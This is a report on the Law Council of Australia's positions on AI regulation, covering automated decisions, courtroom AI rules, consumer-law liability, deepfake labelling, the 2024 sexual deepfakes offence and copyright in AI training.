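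The privacy disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 is a much smaller reform. It gives people no right to find out how a system assessed them, have a human review the result, or contest it. The Law Council contrasted this with the European Union, which since 2018 has prohibited most fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Compliance may also be a problem. In an October 2025 review, the OAIC found that 74 per cent of agencies with authority to use ADM had not disclosed their use in the information they publish under freedom of information law.

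In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier, after many IT errors and failures to put social security policy into practice. The employment department said IT changes, guidance and training were being put in place, but advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions.

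### AI in the courtroom

In August 2023 the Law Council opposed using AI and automated decision-making in courtrooms and the wider justice system, except for automated transcription. It objected most to uses that would limit a judge's discretion. It was concerned that a system that predicts the future from historical data could undermine due process, and it said judgments should depend on all the circumstances of the case.

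In its May 2024 submission, the Law Council gave Estonia as an example of AI reducing backlogs and costs, writing that the country's justice ministry had in 2022 implemented a project to create an "AI judge" for small claims. The example is wrong. In February 2022 the ministry publicly denied that it was developing a robot judge and said it was looking at automating procedural steps. The Law Council's footnote cites a September 2022 University of New South Wales article, not the ministry.

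This passage is weak evidence that the Law Council changed its view. The Law Council attached its 2023 submission to the same document, so the senators received both the example and the earlier opposition.

By June 2025 the Law Council was advising the Federal Court that a broad ban on generative AI would be "neither practical nor proportionate". This is mostly compatible with its 2023 objection. The 2025 advice concerned people who use AI to prepare or present a case, whereas the objection was mainly about AI that influences the judge's decision. The 2023 submission also acknowledged that law practices were already using AI and did not ask them to stop.

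The Law Council became more open to the use of AI in hearings. In 2025 it said "there may be a place for AI tools in the courtroom" with suitable controls, for example to help a witness with a disability or to spare a victim from giving evidence in person. It also saw risks of false evidence and witness tampering.

The 2025 submission says little about judges. It suggests separate guidance for them, which the court could write internally and need not publish. There is no sign that the Law Council now accepts AI that decides cases. But unpublished guidance would be a strange choice, because the Law Council wants government agencies to publish how they use AI, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales had already published guidelines for judges.

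### Rules for people who use AI in litigation

The Law Council preferred a practice note to guidelines, mainly because self-represented litigants, unlike lawyers, have no professional duties that cover AI, and a practice note is easier to enforce. The Law Council proposed that the note combine general principles with specific disclosure rules.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, issued on 16 April 2026, applies to lawyers, litigants, witnesses and others who file or produce documents. The table compares it with the Law Council's preliminary advice and with the New South Wales Supreme Court's rules as the Law Council described them in June 2025.

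| Subject | NSW Supreme Court | Law Council's advice | Federal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | The author states in the document that citations exist and are accurate and relevant | A similar statement may be appropriate, but the court should consider whether it is useful | The person responsible confirms that authorities exist and support the point |
| Affidavits and witness statements | No generative AI for the content | No generative AI, with limited exceptions such as formatting and checked data | Allowed if the document reflects the witness's own knowledge, with disclosure of some uses |
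| Expert reports | Experts need the court's permission | No general need for permission, but experts disclose AI use and form their own opinions | No permission rule, but the opinion and reasoning should be the expert's own, with disclosure of some uses |
| Restricted information | Users keep it out of AI tools unless it stays confidential, does not train a model and serves only that case | A similar rule, possibly covering all confidential information about a case | Users must not enter it in a way that breaches existing duties |

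The Federal Court's note has the structure the Law Council suggested, but is more permissive about evidence. The Law Council feared that AI could replace a witness's own words, and wanted to keep it out of most witness statements. The court instead requires disclosure at the start of the document if AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on, created images or recordings, or could affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court uses it.

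The Law Council also wanted self-represented litigants to disclose, at a minimum, any use of generative AI in material they had produced without a lawyer. The court did not make this a general rule, though it can order disclosure in any particular case. The Law Council's *Litigants in Person Practice Note* (November 2025) recommended clear guidance on checking and disclosing AI material, Australasian Lawyer reported.

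It is hard to say how much the Law Council influenced the result, because the court consulted widely and the Law Society of NSW favoured a similar combination of principles and disclosure rules for evidence.

The Law Council had hoped that other courts would follow the Federal Court's approach. For now, a Sydney lawyer who works in both courts may have to prepare affidavits under different rules. By mid-2025, several other New South Wales courts and tribunals had also adopted the state's stricter approach. In its April 2026 advice to the Fair Work Commission, the Law Council again asked for fewer inconsistencies between jurisdictions and suggested that the commission use more discretion while people got used to the new requirements.

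Under the Federal Court's note, people must be able to tell the court which generative AI they used, how and why. This requirement may be difficult to meet. The Law Council had warned that AI was becoming part of ordinary software, so users might not realise they were using it.

### Lawyers' duties and confidential information

The Law Council says AI does not change a lawyer's responsibility for the work. Lawyers must not mislead a court, even unintentionally, and must use proper skill and diligence, which in practice means checking that each case they cite exists and supports the argument. In its June 2025 submission, the Law Council cited a database of court decisions involving content invented by AI, which then had 150 cases, 40 of them from May.

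Specialist legal tools also made mistakes. In a May 2024 study by Stanford researchers, two of them gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and a third did so more than 34 per cent of the time. The Law Council noted that critics disputed the method and that the technology had since improved, but it still thought lawyers needed to check the output of that generation of tools line by line.

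The Law Council was less sure about formal certificates, because a barrister may rely on work by a solicitor's firm without knowing how every part was prepared. It also thought frequent disclosure would become a burden, while a standard disclaimer on most documents would give the court very little information. It suggested that the court explore an exception for unchecked AI documents in civil cases, if they are unlikely to be contentious and the lawyer discloses which parts nobody has checked.

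Uploading a client's documents to an AI tool risks breaching confidentiality, even if the tool's output is accurate. The provider's staff may be able to see the documents, or the provider may use them to train a model. The client could also lose legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure.

Removing names from data does not always protect confidential information. The Law Council gave the example of a bank's loan applications and property valuations. Someone could use anonymised versions to train a system that copies the bank's lending process, and the bank would be unlikely to find out. An AI provider's promise not to train on "Confidential Information" may not prevent this if the contract defines that term mainly as personal details.

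The Federal Court adds that even a closed tool can cause a breach if someone later uses its output for a different purpose. This matters for documents that one side must hand over during a case, because the other side can normally use them only for that case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Generative AI Resources* (2026) refers lawyers to their law society or bar association for more detailed guidance.

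The Law Council's Young Lawyers Committee is also concerned about how AI may affect junior lawyers, who learn by writing first drafts and correcting their mistakes. If AI does this work, they may take longer to develop the skills they will need to check other people's drafts. Court rules can do little about this, and the Law Council had no solution in 2025.

### AI legal advice for the public

People can also get a contract or legal argument from a chatbot without a lawyer. In May 2024 the Law Council warned that the result may look correct but contain errors or be unsuitable for the person's circumstances. State laws restrict who can give legal advice, but the Law Council said that nothing regulated generative AI tools that provide advice or documents directly to the public. It wanted regulation to account for the risks to consumers but did not specify a licence, ban or standard.

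Lawyers have a financial interest in restricting AI legal tools, although the risk to consumers is real. Someone who relies on a bad AI-drafted contract may not discover the problem until a dispute arises, and may have trouble getting compensation. But many people who use a chatbot cannot afford a lawyer, so their alternative may be no advice. The Law Council accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it told the Federal Court that a broad ban on generative AI could hinder access to justice.

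## Assigning responsibility for AI harms, deepfakes and copyright

Someone who loses money because of an AI product has to work out who should pay. One company may have trained the model, another built a product on it, and a third sold it. In August 2023 the Law Council of Australia said that every party in this supply chain, "from the original developer to the final supplier", must be accountable for the use of AI. Its later advice on consumer law was less definite, because its members disagreed about whether the existing law was good enough.

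### Responsibility along the supply chain

The Law Council thought accountability depends on information. A business needs to understand how the AI it deploys works, and a regulator needs to be able to check that the business is managing the risks. The Law Council therefore wanted disclosure at each stage of the supply chain. It also wanted any allocation of risk to account for the parties' bargaining power. Otherwise, a large developer could use its standard contract to pass liability to a small business that has no way to inspect the model.

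The Law Council suggested that anyone who publishes AI should have to name a human contact. It compared this person to a "public officer", someone an organisation appoints as its official contact. This would make it easier to know where to send a complaint. But the Law Council did not say whether the contact would be personally liable or have to be in Australia. If neither is required, a customer might still struggle to recover money from an overseas developer.

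Some contributors to the submission also wanted AI software to be checked before release. The Law Council suggested car regulation as a possible model. Manufacturers cannot sell cars without extensive testing and approval, but most AI software goes through no similar process. The Law Council said a highly specialised, independent body would have to run the tests.

### How the Australian Consumer Law applies

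The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is the national statute on misleading conduct, unfair terms, consumer guarantees and product safety. The Law Council thought that several of its rules could already apply to AI:

- A business must not mislead its customers. Courts have applied this rule to algorithms, and the hotel comparison site Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers about room rates.
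- A business must not use unfair terms in standard contracts with consumers or small businesses. An AI provider might break this rule by excluding liability for its own negligence. The term would be void, and since November 2023 the provider could also face penalties.
- Goods must be of acceptable quality, fit for purpose and match their description, and suppliers must provide services with due care and skill. These consumer guarantees cover purchases under A$100,000, as well as more expensive products of a kind that people ordinarily buy for personal or household use.
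- A manufacturer can be liable if a safety defect in its goods injures someone. Goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, so they do not have to be free of all risk.

The consumer guarantees suit complicated supply chains quite well because a customer can seek a remedy from the supplier without first finding out which company caused the fault. The manufacturer may also be liable.

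The Law Council also cited a Canadian case as evidence that a business remains responsible for the tasks it gives to AI. In that case, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

### Downloaded software and the insurer's mistake

The ACL expressly counts computer software as goods, but state and territory sale-of-goods statutes do not. In a 2010 case, the Supreme Court of New South Wales suggested that downloaded software is not goods under the state's statute, though the same program could be if it came on a storage device. Since most AI software is available online, much of it may fall outside these statutes.

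This gap probably matters most to businesses. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system for A$300,000 may not count as a consumer under the ACL, because the system is too expensive and is not a household product. The state statute implies promises about quality into sales of goods, but the hospital might find that it does not cover a download. The hospital could still negotiate a warranty in the contract.

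Contract law has a different problem, which the Law Council illustrated with an example based on an article by Mark Giancaspro. An insurer sells car insurance through its website, using software that assesses each applicant, sets the premium and carries out the contract automatically. The software is supposed to accept only reliable drivers. But it finds online that one applicant has impressive professional achievements and classes them as reliable without relying on their driving history, which a human agent would not have done.

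If an insurer's software agrees to cover an untrustworthy driver who then crashes and makes a claim, the insurer may want to escape the contract by arguing that it was made by mistake. Courts sometimes allow this, but usually only if a party misunderstood something about the agreement. Here, both sides knew they were agreeing to car insurance, and the software made the kind of decision its code allowed. The Law Council said it was unclear whether the insurer could rely on the doctrine of mistake. It thought it would be absurd if the insurer could not, because no reasonable insurer would have meant to cover such a driver.

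Holding the insurer to the contract seems less absurd from the driver's side, because the driver may have answered every question honestly and paid every premium, while the insurer chose the software and could have tested it. If insurers could cancel whenever their software judged badly, customers would not know whether they had cover until they made a claim. The Law Council's principle of accountability also seems to support enforcing the contract. The Law Council asked the government to clarify who is liable when AI does not perform as expected and someone suffers a loss, but it did not propose a rule.

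### The Treasury's review of consumer law

In October 2024 the Treasury asked whether the Australian Consumer Law needed to change because of AI. The main response from the profession was the Law Council of Australia's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), lodged on 20 November. The Law Council first objected that the Treasury had not made clear which technologies concerned it, and had assumed that new rules would go into existing statutes, which the government had not yet decided. It also confirmed that it preferred Option 2, the framework statute, for the mandatory guardrails.

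Some Law Council members thought the Australian Consumer Law was already poorly suited to AI and would remain so unless amended. Others, including the Competition and Consumer Committee of the Business Law Section, thought it could be applied to AI, as it had been to other complex technologies. The Committee recommended starting with education if people found the law hard to apply.

As a compromise, the Law Council supported amending the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) only for demonstrated harms that neither the ACL nor other laws, including the government's planned ban on unfair trading practices, could address. It wanted to limit the ACL to consumer harms and deal with problems such as misinformation and discrimination elsewhere.

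There is a good case for leaving the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) unchanged. It states general principles, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces it, has won cases about misleading algorithms against Uber, iSelect and Trivago. Some supposedly new problems are also familiar. AI products can change after sale, but so can online games, which the Law Council said the ACL already dealt with effectively. The Law Council also warned that companies might exploit gaps in rules written specifically for AI.

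Despite the ACCC's victories, ordinary consumers may still struggle to use the law. A regulator can investigate a company and pay for experts, but someone with a faulty AI product may have trouble proving what went wrong. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) called the opacity of AI and algorithms the largest challenge for consumers. The Law Council of Australia reported similar concerns from its Australian Consumer Law Committee, which pointed to backlogs in state tribunals and the cost of expert evidence. Education would do little to solve either problem. The committee suggested a specialist ombudsman for consumer complaints.

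Product updates may also expose a weakness in the law on safety defects. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. This defence makes more sense for a toaster, which the manufacturer no longer controls after the sale, than for a home robot that becomes dangerous after the manufacturer updates its software.

The Law Council listed several possible reforms but did not choose between them, saying it had not had enough time to consult its members. The options included guidance from regulators, clearer duties for AI suppliers and mandatory safety standards. For example, a standard could require smart home devices to have a local override, so that an abusive former partner could not control them remotely.

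The Law Council was more definite about two proposals to change what people must prove. It had previously supported one from the Australian Human Rights Commission, under which the law would presume that an organisation responsible for a decision is liable for it, even if AI made the decision, unless the organisation proved otherwise. The Law Council still thought people would also need a cheap and clear way to challenge decisions.

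It did not support a European Union proposal to presume, under certain conditions, a causal link to the harm and require the manufacturer to disprove it. The Australian proposal would help someone whose bank blames its software for a decision, but would do less for someone injured by a robot whose workings they cannot inspect. Causation may be the hardest thing for that person to prove.

The Law Council suggested in its submission that in some cases an AI system "may be deemed solely responsible" for learning consumers' preferences and acting on them. This is difficult to reconcile with its 2023 position. An AI system has no money to pay compensation, so the consumer would have nobody to claim from. Elsewhere in the submission, the Law Council said that businesses are responsible for the AI they use, which is a much better rule for consumers.

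The Treasury concluded in its final report in October 2025 that people who buy AI products have broadly the same protections as people who buy other goods and services. This was closer to the view of the members who thought the ACL was adequate.

### Labelling AI-generated content

Liability rules are less useful when the person who caused the harm is anonymous. In 2023 the Law Council gave the example of a fake voicemail in which a family member seems to ask for money or keys. Fraud is already illegal, but the law usually operates after the victim has lost something, and only if somebody detects the fake and finds the person responsible.

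The Law Council of Australia proposed a basic transparency duty for people who create and use AI systems. They would have to label AI-generated content as such and, where possible, name the system that made it. The label would have to be part of the content and difficult to remove. In some contexts, they would also have to disclose who created and distributed the content. The Law Council saw this duty as a minimum step that the government could commit to while it considered other rules.

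It acknowledged that the government would need to work out the form of the label, how permanent it could be, and when to require it. Scammers have no reason to comply, and people can remove a label by photographing the screen or re-recording the voice. Labelling could make some scams more convincing if people came to assume that anything unlabelled was real. Naming the creator could also expose someone who had good reason to publish anonymously.

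A broad duty would also cover a lot of harmless material. The Law Council said the problem with a deepfake is its purpose and use, not the technology. The draft EU AI Act, which it suggested adapting, had a narrower rule for realistic fakes, with exceptions for law enforcement, free expression and the arts. Labels are probably most useful for content from businesses and political parties, which have reputations to protect and are easier to find. In May 2024 the Law Council also supported a law on truth in political advertising and wanted it drafted to cover AI.

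The guardrails that the government dropped in December 2025 included a labelling duty.

### The sexual deepfakes law

Parliament dealt with sexual deepfakes separately. Sharing "private sexual material" without consent was already a federal crime, but only if a reasonable person would expect the material to be private. Federal prosecutors thought the offence might not cover someone who put a woman's face on a publicly available pornographic video, since neither the face nor the video was private.

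The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024 replaced the privacy test with one based on consent. The main offence is using a phone or internet service to share sexual material showing someone who is, or appears to be, an adult, while knowing that the person shown does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. It covers real, altered and entirely AI-generated material. Separate offences cover sexual material showing children.

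The maximum penalty is six years in prison. It rises to seven if the person also created or altered the material, or had already received at least three civil penalty orders for certain breaches of online safety law. Making a deepfake without sharing it is not an offence under these provisions.

In its submission *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024), lodged on 30 July, the Law Council of Australia supported clear federal offences in principle but raised concerns about proportionality. It backed the bill's passage with drafting changes. The submission arrived a week after the Senate committee's only public hearing, so senators could not question the Law Council's witnesses about it. According to *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*, the Law Council complained that its members had not had time to consider every issue.

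The table compares some of the Law Council's requests, as described in the *Key Issues* chapter of the Senate committee's report, with the *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*.

| Issue | Law Council's position | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sharing | Prosecutors should have to prove a breach of community standards | Sharing that a reasonable person would find acceptable is an exception, which the defendant has to raise |
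| Recklessness | Not enough for offences with such long sentences | Enough, and includes giving no thought to consent |
| Maximum penalty | Large differences from state and territory penalties, generally about three years, are undesirable | Six years, or seven for the aggravated offences |
| Suspects under 16 | Federal prosecutors should approve each case, and police should be able to give cautions | No specific provision for either |

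The first issue matters because the offence is broad. Suppose a man posts a holiday photo with a topless stranger in the background without considering whether she would agree. The photo shows her breasts, and giving no thought to consent counts as recklessness, so he has committed the offence unless an exception applies. He would have to point to some evidence that a reasonable person would find the post acceptable. Prosecutors would then have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

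A court would probably acquit him, but the Law Council did not want to rely on police and prosecutors to decide which cases deserved a charge. The Attorney-General's Department thought the exceptions kept the offence proportionate. The Australian Human Rights Commission disagreed with the Law Council on penalties, saying long sentences reflected the seriousness of the harm and would deter offenders.

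There was also a dispute about whether the old law had a gap. Scarr, a Coalition senator, pointed out that official notes to the 2018 law gave the example of a face transposed onto another person's body. The Law Council agreed that the existing aggravated offences might not cover deepfakes, but thought that a more general offence of misusing a phone or internet service probably would. It wanted to keep some features of that offence because they made the law more certain. The government replied, in the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*, that the new offences were also technology-neutral.

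The committee recommended passing the bill, and parliament passed it on 21 August 2024, according to *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* (Dreyfus, 2024). The offences took effect on 3 September. In a news item with the same title as its submission, the Law Council of Australia said it had played a "critical role" and that three of the committee's recommendations reflected its advice. Those recommendations were to review the three-order threshold after two years, continue work on consistent state and federal offences, and strengthen education about respectful relationships. But parliament made none of the drafting changes in the table.

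The government accepted all three recommendations, so the review of the threshold is due from September 2026. The aggravated offence for repeat offenders may rarely apply, because the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, told the committee that she knew of nobody who had offended more than three times. New South Wales has since passed its own law on producing or distributing sexual deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW*.

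### Copyright and AI training

Developers train generative AI on huge collections of text, images and speech, much of it protected by copyright. Training usually involves copying this material, so developers may need permission from the owners. A text and data mining exception would let them copy it for computer analysis without permission.

The Law Council of Australia took no position on copyright in August 2023. The government's Discussion Paper had excluded the subject, which the Attorney-General was considering separately. The Law Council said only that there had been no detailed policy work on it and that the government should deal with it quickly. In November 2024, the Law Council was still expecting recommendations from the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group, which the Attorney-General had set up in December 2023.

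In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. It asked the reference group to consider other questions, including whether Australia should have a new paid licensing system for AI training. The decision favoured writers, artists and publishers who wanted developers to pay for their work. However, Australian copyright law generally does not apply to copying done overseas, where much AI training takes place.

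The Intellectual Property Committee's December 2025 submission neither endorsed nor opposed a licensing system. It was not made on behalf of the Law Council as a whole.
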